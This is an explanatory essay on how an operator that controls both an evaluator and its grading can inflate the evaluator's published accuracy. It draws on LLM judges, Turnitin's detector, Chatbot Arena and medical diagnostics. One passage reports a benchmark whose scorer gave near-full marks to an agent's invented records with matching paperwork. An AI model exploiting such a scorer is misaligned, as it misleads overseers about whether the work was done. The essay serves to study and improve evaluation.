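# Can an evaluator's track record be gamed when one operator grades both the evaluator and the evaluated?

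## What an evaluator's track record is and who controls it

An evaluator examines cases and issues a verdict on each one, as accountants do with company books and laboratories do with blood samples. Large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) have recently begun to do this too. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice, known as LLM-as-a-judge, as giving a model one or more candidate answers and having it return a score, a ranking or a selection.

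People who depend on an evaluator can seldom check each verdict, so they rely on its track record, a figure for how often it has been right. To produce that figure, someone has to review old verdicts, work out the right answers, and count how many verdicts were correct. Often the evaluator's operator does this, and sometimes the operator also built what is being evaluated. A track record produced this way can make the evaluator look better than it is.

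### The roles

Suppose a company runs an AI judge that passes or fails pieces of computer code, and the company's website states how accurate the judge is. The AI judge is the *evaluator*, and the company that runs it and keeps its record is the *operator*. The programmer or coding model that submitted the code is the *subject*. Each pass or fail is a *ruling*. Later, a *grader* looks at the submission again and decides whether the ruling was right. The company stores the rulings and the grader's decisions in a *ledger*, from which it computes the track record.

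The grader in this arrangement need not be independent of the operator. It may be an employee, a second AI model on the company's servers, or the engineer who wrote the judge's instructions. If the code comes from a coding model that the company sells, the company also owns the subject.

Turnitin, whose software checks student writing for plagiarism, came close to this case in 2023 when it released a detector of AI-written text. The detector judged students' papers, and Turnitin's own tests produced the error rates it gave to schools. OpenAI held more of the roles in GDPval, a test of AI models on work tasks from 44 occupations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI commissioned the tasks, tested its own models alongside competitors' models, built an AI judge on GPT-5, and published how often the judge agreed with human experts whom OpenAI had recruited. The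 headline results came from the experts, not the AI judge, and a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, took first place. One operator holding most of the roles therefore does not prove that the record was gamed.

### From a ruling to a published figure

A ruling passes through five steps on its way into the record, and the operator has decisions to make at each.

The operator decides which submissions the evaluator judges. Seven weeks after launching its AI-writing detector, Turnitin (2023) raised the minimum document length from 150 words to 300 because its tests showed better accuracy on longer texts. The change is reasonable, but it also keeps shorter, harder documents out of the detector's track record from then on.

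The judge then issues its ruling, following instructions the operator wrote and a threshold the operator set for when a doubtful case becomes a fail. In EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool*, Turnitin's chief product officer said that the tool flagged text only when it was 98 percent sure, to keep false positives (human writing flagged as AI writing) below 1 percent. Raising a threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, so an operator that publishes only its false-positive rate can lower that rate as far as it likes without disclosing the added misses.

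Next, someone decides what the right answer is. The procedure for doing so is the *reference standard*, and a track record requires one. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that nobody can establish how often a judge's verdicts are correct without "gold labels", meaning answers that the grader treats as true. Before launching its AI detector, Turnitin claimed that it caught 97 percent of ChatGPT and GPT-3 text with fewer than one false positive in 100 (Times Higher Education, *Turnitin announces AI detector with ‘97 per cent accuracy’*). That claim rested on the company's own laboratory tests. After launch, Turnitin found that real use gave different results. It then ran 800,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT's release through the detector. Their dates established that none contained ChatGPT text, so they were a strong standard for measuring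 false alarms but could not show how much ChatGPT text the detector misses.

OpenAI had no such shortcut, because its experts had to judge which of two pieces of work was better. By Patwardhan and colleagues' measure, the experts agreed with one another 70.8 percent of the time. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that human judgement is an uncertain standard in general. They say researchers mostly validate AI judges by their agreement with people, even though there is little consensus on how to collect human judgements or on what the criteria mean.

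The operator computes the evaluator's score, choosing the measure and which entries count. For example, OpenAI's judge agreed with the experts 65.7 percent of the time, averaged over three runs. That figure excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the judge often could not handle or was less likely to grade reliably, and any sample on which it hit a system error. Reporting only the best run would have produced an equal or higher figure.

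The last step is publication, after which other people act on the number, as when a school buys the detector or a teacher questions a student. Turnitin announced that false positives were more common when the detector found less than 20 percent AI writing in a document, and it began marking such results with an asterisk. It did not disclose the exact rate, as the education news site K-12 Dive noted. OpenAI published its exclusions and its finding that its judge agreed less well with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models. Outsiders would have had little chance of noticing if it had left these out.

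### A thousand submissions

In this example, the code-judging company's ledger lists 1,000 submissions, of which 200 are faulty and 800 are sound. We assume for now that the grader knows which are which.

| | Judge fails it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Sound | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of faulty cases that the evaluator fails (120 of 200, or 60 percent). *Specificity* is the share of sound cases that it passes (720 of 800, or 90 percent). *Accuracy* is the share of all rulings that were right (120 plus 720, or 840, of 1,000, which is 84 percent).

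A reader who sees only an evaluator's accuracy cannot tell whether the evaluator is good or the batch was easy. The judge's accuracy of 84 percent is only four percentage points higher than that of an evaluator that passed every submission unread, which would be right about the 800 sound ones and have a sensitivity of zero. Accuracy also changes with the mix of cases. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge would score 75 percent if half the submissions were faulty and 88.5 percent if only one in 20 were. In the second case, passing everything unread would score 95 percent.

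The choice of denominator matters just as much. The judge wrongly failed 80 sound submissions, which are 10 percent of all sound submissions and 40 percent of all failed ones. An operator could call either figure the judge's false alarm rate. Turnitin published both kinds of figure, a rate of under 1 percent of human-written documents and a rate of about 4 percent of the sentences its detector highlighted. Turnitin explained that these were different metrics, but a hurried reader could easily mistake them for the same measurement applied to documents and to sentences.

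The evaluator's track record is also a different thing from the pass rate of its subjects, although companies publish both and both come from the same rulings. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the pass rate and the truth. With *s* for the share of submissions that are sound, the expected pass rate is

*s* × specificity + (1 − *s*) × (1 − sensitivity).

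(They count a correct answer as the positive case, so their two labels are reversed.) For the thousand submissions, the pass rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, which matches the true share of sound work. The judge made 160 mistakes, but the 80 sound submissions it failed offset the 80 faulty ones it passed. If half the submissions were faulty, the judge would pass 65 percent when only 50 percent were sound. A believable pass rate is therefore no evidence that the individual rulings were right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) starts from the same formula and adds that judges still make errors after researchers have tuned their prompts or trained them on human labels.

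### Gaming and drift

An operator games a record when it makes one of these decisions to raise the score. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how companies that sell a client both training data and evaluation have a motive to build tests around that client's strengths. This is an argument about incentives, not a documented case of fraud.

An evaluator's track record can also change unintentionally. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners grade a model's outputs with a tool that used the grades to select automatic checks. The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading changed their criteria, and some went back and changed earlier grades. The researchers named this "criteria drift". The study is small and qualitative, and it does not estimate how much such drift would change an accuracy figure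 or in which direction. But the figure is likely to rise if an operator rechecks its evaluator's apparent mistakes more closely than its apparent successes, because rechecking an apparent mistake can only leave the count of mistakes unchanged or reduce it.

Suppose the code judge failed 80 submissions that were labeled sound. In one company, a manager who wants a better number tells the grader to relabel 40 of them as faulty. In another, a conscientious grader rereads all 80 with the judge's explanations and comes to agree with the judge about 40. Either way, the ledger now lists 240 submissions as faulty, of which the judge failed 160, and 760 as sound, of which it passed 720. Accuracy has risen from 84 to 88 percent, sensitivity from 60 to 67 percent and specificity from 90 to 95 percent, although the judge has not changed. An outsider with only the ledger cannot distinguish these two companies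 from each other or from a third whose grader really had made 40 errors and corrected them.

Turnitin's revisions show how ordinary the process can be. Complaints about false positives led the company to test further. It then raised the minimum length, changed how it aggregated sentences at the start and end of a document, and limited its claimed false positive rate of under 1 percent to documents with more than 20 percent detected AI writing. The pre-launch claim that Times Higher Education quoted had no such limit. The company publicly explained the changes, and nothing suggests bad faith, but the claimed rate remained "less than 1 percent" while applying to a narrower set of documents.

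### Why one operator often holds every role

The most obvious reason is cost. In GDPval, an expert needed more than an hour, on average, to grade one comparison, and OpenAI offered its AI judge as a faster and cheaper substitute. Shankar and colleagues observe that fully aligning an AI judge with its user would require the user to label every output, which defeats the purpose of having the judge. Labelling only a sample is cheaper. In one setting Lee and colleagues analyze, about 200 human-labelled cases are enough to estimate the true share of correct answers with an interval less than ten percentage points wide. At GDPval's pace, that would still take over 200 hours of expert time, and the operator is usually the only party with a reason to pay for it.

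The operator also keeps the submissions and rulings on its own servers, so an outsider who wants to regrade them has to negotiate access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, lists access, security and the handling of information among the terms such an agreement must settle, and warns that newcomers need time to learn each developer's systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that regulators require companies to give outside evaluators the information they need, so that companies cannot pass by withholding it, and to pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator.

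Some of the secrecy is legitimate. Students' papers are private, and a test loses its value once the subjects have seen the answers. Shankar's team gave its nine practitioners a stand-in task because their real data might have been under non-disclosure agreements. The speed of automated grading also makes outside checks difficult. In the seven weeks to mid-May 2023, Turnitin's detector processed 38.5 million submissions and reported more than 20 percent AI writing in 9.6 percent of them, or about 3.7 million documents, which is more than any outside panel could have graded in that time.

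### When the answer comes from outside

An operator who holds all the roles has less power when a later event supplies the right answer. In the spring of 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast "tornado" or "no tornado" for 18 districts of the United States, scored his own forecasts and published the results. In *The Finley Affair*, Murphy (1996) pools the forecasts for a total of 2,803, of which 96.6 percent were correct. Two months after publication the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have scored 98.2 percent. Finley correctly forecast 28 of 51 tornadoes, a sensitivity of 55 percent, and raised 72 false alarms.

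Gilbert needed no permission to say so. The outcomes came from the weather and Finley had printed his counts, so anyone could recompute the score, and three critics did so within six months. One of them, the philosopher C. S. Peirce, proposed sensitivity plus specificity minus one as the measure. It gives Finley 0.52 and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado zero; the code judge would get 0.5. The choice of measure was still open, though. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research body, also reports a 36 percent improvement on chance for the same forecasts, and an odds ratio of roughly 45. This means that, by Finley's counts, the odds of a tornado were about 45 times as high after a forecast of "tornado" as after one of "no tornado", although most of his tornado forecasts were false alarms.

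Finley also had some control over how his tornado forecasts were scored. He wrote the rule that a tornado forecast counted as correct only if the funnel cloud's path lay clearly within the district during the forecast period. He also conceded that his more than 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the territory, and a tornado that no station reported would have counted as a success for "no tornado". Similarly, when a program that the code judge passed crashes in front of customers, the crash counts against the judge's record whether or not the company wants it to, provided that someone traces it back to the ruling. For a disputed student essay there is usually no such event, so what goes on the evaluator's record depends on whom the operator asked.

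## Choosing which rulings are checked and counted

A grader can score only the rulings it is sent, and an operator with a limited budget tends to check the ones that cause trouble first. At the code-judging company those are the fails, because programmers will complain when the judge rejects their sound work but have no reason to when it passes their faulty work. Statisticians use the term *partial verification* for cases where an operator checks only some rulings and the ruling itself affects which ones.

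### Checking only the fails

Suppose the company follows up all 200 fails and none of the 800 passes. Its reviewers find that 120 of the failed submissions were faulty and 80 were sound. The judge passed another 80 faulty submissions, which stay undiscovered. The judge caught all 120 faults the company knows about, so its measured sensitivity is 100 percent instead of 60. Its measured specificity is zero, because the only submissions known to be sound are the 80 it wrongly failed, but the operator can leave that figure out.

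Medical researchers have long had this problem. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which settles the diagnosis, only to men whose PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so little is known about how many men below it have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* states that, in general, checking only the positive results overstates sensitivity and understates specificity.

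Now suppose the company also checks a random tenth of the passes. On average, those 80 submissions will include 8 faulty ones and 72 sound ones. If the company pools everything it has checked, it will find that the judge caught 120 of 128 known faults, or 94 percent, and passed 72 of 152 sound submissions, or 47 percent. Both figures are still badly wrong, because the company checked every fail but only one pass in ten.

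The remedy is to count each checked pass ten times. The 8 faulty passes then stand for 80 and the 72 sound ones for 720, which restores the true sensitivity of 60 percent and specificity of 90 percent. Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, the method takes the proportions found among the checked cases and uses them to estimate how many of the unchecked cases have the condition. Let *f* be the share of all rulings that are fails, *a* the share of checked fails that prove faulty, and *b* the share of checked passes that prove faulty. Then

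sensitivity = *f* × *a* / (*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *b*)

specificity = (1 − *f*) × (1 − *b*) / ((1 − *f*) × (1 − *b*) + *f* × (1 − *a*)).

For the code judge, *f* is 0.2, *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.1. Sensitivity is 0.12 / 0.20, or 60 percent, and specificity is 0.72 / 0.80, or 90 percent.

The formula assumes that, among rulings of the same kind, whether a ruling is checked doesn't depend on whether it was right. Choosing rulings at random guarantees this. If an engineer picks 80 passes that look tidy, they might find three faults instead of eight, and the formula would then give a sensitivity of 80 percent. That figure would be 20 percentage points too high, even though the company could truthfully say it had corrected for partial verification.

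Chance can do similar damage when the sample contains few missed faults, because each one counts as ten in the correction. If an honest random draw included four faulty passes, the corrected sensitivity would be 75 percent, and with twelve it would be 50. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the same warning, based on simulations, about studies with few false negatives. A company that checked only eight of its 800 passes would have a 43 percent chance of finding no faults, and the corrected sensitivity would then be 100 percent.

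Operators may also check both kinds of ruling but use a weaker method for one. In PIOPED, a study of lung scans for detecting blood clots, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, and only 57 of them had angiography, the standard test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of any later evidence of a clot. The code company would do something similar if its engineers reviewed every fail but it counted a pass as correct unless a customer complained. If customers complain about a quarter of the 80 missed faults, the ledger will contain only 20 misses, and sensitivity, specificity and accuracy will all look better than they are.

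| What the company checks | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Every ruling | 60% | 90% |
| Fails only | 100% | 0% |
| Fails and a random tenth of passes, unweighted | 94% | 47% |
| The same, with each checked pass counted ten times | 60% | 90% |
| Fails by engineers' review, passes by customer complaints | 86% | 91% |

### Outcomes that the ruling prevents

The company could go back and inspect the passes it skipped. In other settings, the ruling prevents anyone from collecting the evidence that would test it. When a judge refuses bail, the defendant stays in jail, and nobody can find out whether he would have returned for trial. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized this in 2017 as the *selective labels* problem, with bail decisions as their main example. The label is the outcome that would show whether the ruling was right, and it exists only for defendants the judge released. *Bridging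 Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through the same example and calls the problem pervasive well beyond criminal justice.

The code company has this problem if it relies on crashes during customer use to identify faulty submissions, because submissions that the judge fails never reach customers. The company learns that 720 of the judge's 800 passes worked and 80 did not, but it learns nothing about the 200 fails. It can report that 90 percent of the submissions the judge passed were sound, and it can raise that figure by making the judge harsher. If the judge failed 180 of the 200 faulty submissions and 400 of the 800 sound ones, 400 of its 420 passes would work, or 95 percent, but its accuracy across all 1,000 submissions would drop from 84 to 58 percent.

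Without further assumptions, the 800 known outcomes give only a range for the judge's accuracy, from 72 percent if every fail was wrong to 92 percent if every fail was right. Its sensitivity is between zero and 71 percent. Economists call such a result partial identification. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of this kind for cases where the decision-maker saw something that isn't in the records, as a bail judge may in the courtroom. Getting a single figure there requires assuming that the records contain everything relevant to which outcomes are missing, and that every type of case had some chance of producing a known outcome.

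The second assumption often fails. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the law may make some offenders ineligible for bail, so no released defendants resemble them and reweighting cannot correct for their absence. One proposed workaround is to treat a case as a bad risk if several decision-makers would consistently have rejected it. That may be sensible for training a prediction model, but in a track record it would count agreement among evaluators as proof that they were right.

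Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between judges to test algorithms against them. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more defendants than others. The researchers could therefore take the defendants a lenient judge had released, let an algorithm remove those it rated riskiest until it matched a stricter judge's release rate, and compare the behavior of the remaining defendants with that of the people the stricter judge released. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), this "contraction" method showed that algorithms could outperform some judges. The method needs several evaluators who differ in strictness and receive comparable cases, but an operator with a single AI judge has only one evaluator and one threshold. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes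 that every method for filling in the missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. An operator who fills in those outcomes is therefore choosing an assumption that can change the score.

### Striking out awkward cases

An operator can also remove a ruling from the count after checking it. This can be legitimate, for example when a programming task's instructions are so vague that two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a submission meets them. But suppose the company's grader marks half of the judge's 160 mistakes "ambiguous" and strikes them out. The ledger then shows 840 correct rulings out of 920, and the judge's recorded accuracy rises from 84 to 91 percent.

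Each of the 80 exclusions might be defensible on its own. As with one-sided rechecking, the bias comes from looking for cases to exclude only among the mistakes. If the grader had also reviewed the 840 correct rulings and excluded half of them, accuracy would still be 84 percent. Voiding a ruling is also easier to defend than re-examining a disputed answer and reversing it, since the grader only has to say that the case was unclear, not that the judge was right.

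Diagnostic tests also produce unclear results. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* covers a breast cancer test in which a laboratory may report cells as "suspect" instead of benign or malignant. The researchers kept the suspect results as a third row in their results table, and argue that studies should report and adjust for both suspect results and partial verification. With a third row, the code judge's table would show 840 rulings right, 80 wrong and 80 void. Readers could then calculate that its accuracy lies between 84 percent, if all the voided rulings were mistakes, and 92 percent, if all were correct.

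### Publishing the best of many

An operator can also raise the judge's score by running many tests and publishing only the best result. Suppose the company writes 20 versions of the judge's instructions, each with a true accuracy of 84 percent, and tests each on its own random sample of 100 cases. The standard error of each result, the typical size of the error due to chance, is the square root of 0.84 × 0.16 / 100, or about 3.7 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The highest-scoring version should therefore score about 84 + 1.87 × 3.7, or 91 percent, though it is no better than the other 19.

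Larger tests shrink the effect. With 1,000 cases per version, the expected best score is about 86 percent. Running the same judge on 20 batches and publishing the best batch would inflate the score just as much as publishing the best of 20 versions. On a fresh set of cases, the winner's expected score returns to 84 percent.

This kind of selection was central to a 2025 dispute about Chatbot Arena, a website launched by university researchers in 2023 and later renamed LMArena, then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. The site converts these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and sets the probability that visitors prefer model *i* to model *j* at 1 / (1 + e^(β*j* − β*i*)). Developers could enter unreleased versions of their models under invented names, see the results privately,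 and decide which version to release. The site published scores only for released models. The AI models here are subjects, not evaluators, but the arithmetic of picking a winner is the same.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find the private versions, they also collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 in which they asked the models who they were. They identified 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. They found another 16 Meta versions on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The paper's conference abstract adds that one developer tested 27 private versions before releasing one, which took second place.

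Singh and colleagues prove that choosing the best of two or more scores raises the expected result whenever the scores vary by chance. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that one score is at most *x*, the probability that the best of *N* independent scores is at most *x* is *F*(*x*) to the power *N*. This is smaller than *F*(*x*) wherever *F*(*x*) is between zero and one, so the best score tends to be higher than a single score. The proof does not establish the size of the increase, and the researchers could not measure how much Meta or Google had gained because they had no access to the private versions' scores.

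The researchers instead ran an experiment in March 2025, entering two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site. The model belongs to Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site and where several of the researchers worked, as the paper discloses. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the effect of testing more versions, but the paper reports the results inconsistently. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty.

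LMArena, the site's operator, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it fades to zero as new votes come in. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the simulation only drew numbers from a bell curve and that the size of the gain depended entirely on the width chosen for that curve. The main text of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a different procedure, with simulated contests and Bradley-Terry scores, which may be a revision. LMArena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year.

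LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary statistical noise. That is a fair defence of the site's measurements, but a developer who publishes only the better of two scores benefits from this noise. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are 95 percent intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would be expected to score some 20 points too high. More votes per version would reduce this inflation, which may explain much of the difference between LMArena's estimate and higher ones.

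The two simulations also measured different things. The one in LMArena's note used identical versions, so any gain was luck. The paper's used versions that differed in quality, so part of the gain came from finding a better model. When one developer tests 27 versions and another tests one, their published scores are not comparable, even if both models are real and all the votes are honest. LMArena argued that helping developers find their best model is good, and it is good for users of that model.

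### What Arena has changed

LMArena had already promised to tighten its policies after a related episode in April 2025. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized to appeal to human voters. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. The rule it adopted, in its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), doesn't give a number. It marks the score of any model that was first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until "enough" new votes have come in. The site introduced the tag on 18 September 2025.

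Arena's 30 April policy (Arena, 2026) still lets developers test several private versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its test is complete. It sets no fixed limit on the number of private versions and does not require anyone to publish the scores of unreleased ones. But nobody can stop the test of a publicly available model once it has begun, and Arena releases the score. If a model appears on the site shortly before its general release, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.

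New votes reduce the bias, but how much depends on whether the old ones still count. If the code company's winning version scored 91 percent on its first 100 cases, adding 100 new cases will bring the combined score down to about 87.5 percent, and adding 900 will bring it to just under 85 percent. Dropping the first 100 cases would remove the bias at once.

Arena has also started to record changes in what it counts. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing voters 205 of 243 public models, though its code listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that until 30 September 2026 the "steerability" score measured only whether an AI agent fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. An agent that made no mistakes therefore earned no credit, while one that made many had more chances to score.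 Arena now counts every turn that it can judge. Readers can also see from an entry for 12 July 2026 that the scores of one model, Claude Fable 5, on four leaderboards now include only votes from 1 July onwards, but the entry gives no reason.

### Fixing the count in advance

The simplest protection against voiding is to fix the total number of cases in advance. Before the judge sees a batch, the company publishes how many cases are in it and what would make a case void, and afterwards it accounts for every case. If the grader voids 80 of 1,000 cases, the published table still adds up to 1,000. The voiding rule must also apply equally to correct and incorrect rulings, and the grader should preferably apply it before learning how the judge ruled.

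When a company can verify only some rulings, it should check random samples of both fails and passes and publish the sampling rates so that others can weight the results. Checking every fail is seldom the best use of the money. Suppose the company has a budget of 280 checks. If it reviewed all 200 fails and 80 passes, its estimate of sensitivity would have a standard error of about 7.6 percentage points. Reviewing a random 80 fails and 200 passes instead would reduce that to about 4.7 points, because most of the uncertainty is about how many faults are among the passes.

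When a ruling prevents the outcome, random follow-up means letting some rejected cases go ahead. The code company can do this easily by running a random sample of failed programs on a test machine. A court cannot release defendants at random to score its judges, and a hospital would struggle to justify biopsies for men with low PSA. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* accepts that giving every patient the same definitive test may be clinically or ethically inappropriate, and asks researchers to correct for the bias or at least acknowledge it. An operator that cannot follow up at random can still publish the range of scores that the known outcomes allow.

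The operator can counter best-of-many selection by registering each version before testing it and publishing every result. Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena make all scores permanent, including those of private versions, and suggested a limit of three versions per developer at a time. A limit alone would not remove the bias, because the best of three equal versions in the code company's example would still score about 87 percent on average. Publishing all the scores lets readers see how many attempts were made, and a new test of the winner alone gives an unbiased figure.

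Without such rules, published scores can rise even if nothing improves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the market for AI models, with each model's published score set to the highest of its noisy measurements so far. This rule is an assumption chosen to imitate how companies report results in public, not a finding. Under it, a model that never changed would appear to improve each time a lucky measurement set a new record.

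Registration is easier to enforce at Arena than at the code company. Arena's developers have to test on somebody else's website, so a third party knows how many versions they entered. The code company tests its judge on its own servers and can try 20 versions before registering one, unless it keeps a log that would expose the missing entries. Even if it does try 20, the registered version can be tested on new cases that the company has not practised on, and the earlier selection won't inflate its score on those.

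## Deciding what the right answer was

The examples so far assumed that the grader knows which submissions are faulty. In practice the grader has to find out, and the track record can be wrong even when the operator checks and counts every ruling.

### When the ruling helps to set the answer

Suppose the code company's grader opens a submission that the judge has failed, finds the code hard to follow, and records it as faulty because the judge said so. The ledger now shows a correct ruling, but the only evidence for it is the ruling itself. Statisticians call the resulting inflation of the judge's measured accuracy *incorporation bias*. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) names this as one of two sources of bias that prompted the document. By its definition, a reference standard must not use the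 result of the test being evaluated.

The size of the inflation is easy to work out. Let *A* be the evaluator's true accuracy and *q* the share of cases in which the grader copies the ruling. If the copied cases are no harder than the others, and the grader gets the others right, then

measured accuracy = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *A*.

The first term is there because copied cases always count as correct. If the judge's true accuracy is 84 percent and the grader copies half the time, the company measures 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.84, or 92 percent. Measured sensitivity rises from 60 to 80 percent, and measured specificity from 90 to 95. The ledger still lists 200 faulty submissions and 800 sound ones on average, so the copying can't be detected from the totals. With the same grader, a judge that flipped a coin would score 75 percent.

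Graders are more likely to defer to the evaluator on difficult cases, where it makes most of its mistakes. Suppose an evaluator makes 160 mistakes in 1,000 rulings, 120 of them in the hardest 200 cases. If the grader copies the evaluator's rulings on those 200 as the right answers, only the other 40 mistakes are counted, and the evaluator's measured accuracy is 96 percent instead of 84. If the grader copied a random 200 instead, measured accuracy would be about 87 percent.

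Anyone who knew *q* could reverse the formula and recover the true figure, at least for random copying. But a ledger usually records the grader's decision without the reasons for it, and the grader may not know how much the ruling influenced them. Collecting more cases doesn't help either, because according to the FDA guidance, a larger study doesn't reduce bias. A company that graded 100,000 submissions this way would still measure 92 percent, with more confidence.

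Automatic graders can have a similar fault. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited their own benchmark, in which an AI agent downloads pages of trade records, removes duplicates and submits a cleaned set. The scoring program judged correctness by comparing the number of records submitted with the number the agent had declared, and never checked whether they were the right records. An invented set of records with matching paperwork scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set. An empty file with tidy paperwork scored 0.648. Although this benchmark tests an agent rather than an evaluator, here too the system under test supplied part of the answer key.

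The team could fix this because the program that generates the records can also reproduce the correct set. They had registered a prediction about a stress test in advance, and it held under the original scorer, but the effect disappeared when they scored the same runs against the true records. Registering a test in advance stops researchers from choosing a convenient result afterwards, but it cannot correct a faulty reference standard.

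### Re-examining only the disagreements

A more careful company might hire contractors to label all 1,000 submissions without showing them the judge's rulings. The labels will contain errors, so a senior engineer reviews the cases where the label and the ruling differ. This method is called *discrepant analysis*, and it seems like a sensible use of the engineer's time.

Assume that the contractors mislabel 10 percent of submissions, and that their errors have nothing to do with the judge's.

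| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 756 | 84 |
| Judge wrong | 144 | 16 |

The judge agrees with the labels in 772 cases, or 77.2 percent. Both are right in 756 of those and wrong in the other 16. With only two possible answers, the judge and the label always agree when both are wrong. The engineer re-examines the 228 disagreements, makes no mistakes, and finds that the judge was right in 84 of them. The company adds these to the 772 and reports 856 correct rulings, or 85.6 percent. The true figure is 840, or 84 percent, because the company's total includes the 16 shared errors. Nobody checks those cases because nothing marks them as doubtful.

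If *e* is the share of wrong labels, the re-check turns a true accuracy of *A* into *A* + (1 − *A*) × *e*. The second term is never negative, so even with a perfect reviewer the score is either correct or too high. The raw comparison with the labels gives *A* − (2*A* − 1) × *e*, which is too low for any evaluator that is right more than half the time. The re-checked figure is closer to the truth when true accuracy is above two thirds, and the raw figure is closer when it is below. The code judge is above that threshold. If 10 percent of the labels were wrong, a judge that was right 60 percent of the time would score 58 percent before the re-check and 64 percent after it.

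It is also generous to assume that the reviewer makes no mistakes. If the engineer reads the judge's explanations and wrongly accepts a quarter of the 144 that are mistaken, the reported accuracy rises to 89.2 percent. The judge and labellers will also share more than 16 errors if they tend to get the same submissions wrong, as related AI models may.

### The dispute over chlamydia tests

Medical researchers argued about discrepant analysis in the 1990s, when laboratories were introducing tests that detect chlamydia by copying its DNA. The new tests were usually compared with culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the organism from a specimen. Culture misses some infections, so a new test could look wrong when it was right. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) describes how laboratories using discrepant analysis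 ran further tests on specimens that were positive on the new test and negative on culture, and reclassified patients as infected when the further tests supported the new test's result.

Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that the method overestimates sensitivity and specificity, even when a perfect test settles the disagreements. *The Lancet* then printed letters from McGee and Reynolds (1996) and from Schachter, Stamm and Quinn (1996), followed by Hadgu's reply (1996), under the heading *Discrepant analysis and screening for Chlamydia trachomatis*. In *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu (1999) set out to refute one argument for the method, that its estimate of specificity is usually less biased than one from comparison with culture alone and that little bias remains.

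Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are infected. Culture detects 80 of the infections and flags no healthy patients. The new test also detects 80, independently of culture, but wrongly flags 27 of the 900 healthy patients. Its true sensitivity is therefore 80 percent and its true specificity is 97 percent.

Using culture alone as the standard gives the correct sensitivity of 80 percent, since the new test detects 64 of the 80 infections that culture found. But it puts specificity too low, at 95.3 percent, because 16 real infections count as false alarms. A perfect re-check of the 43 disputed positives moves those 16 into the infected group. Specificity then rises to 97.0 percent, which is almost exactly right, but sensitivity rises to 80 out of 96, or 83.3 percent. That is too high because the four infected patients whom both tests missed still count as healthy.

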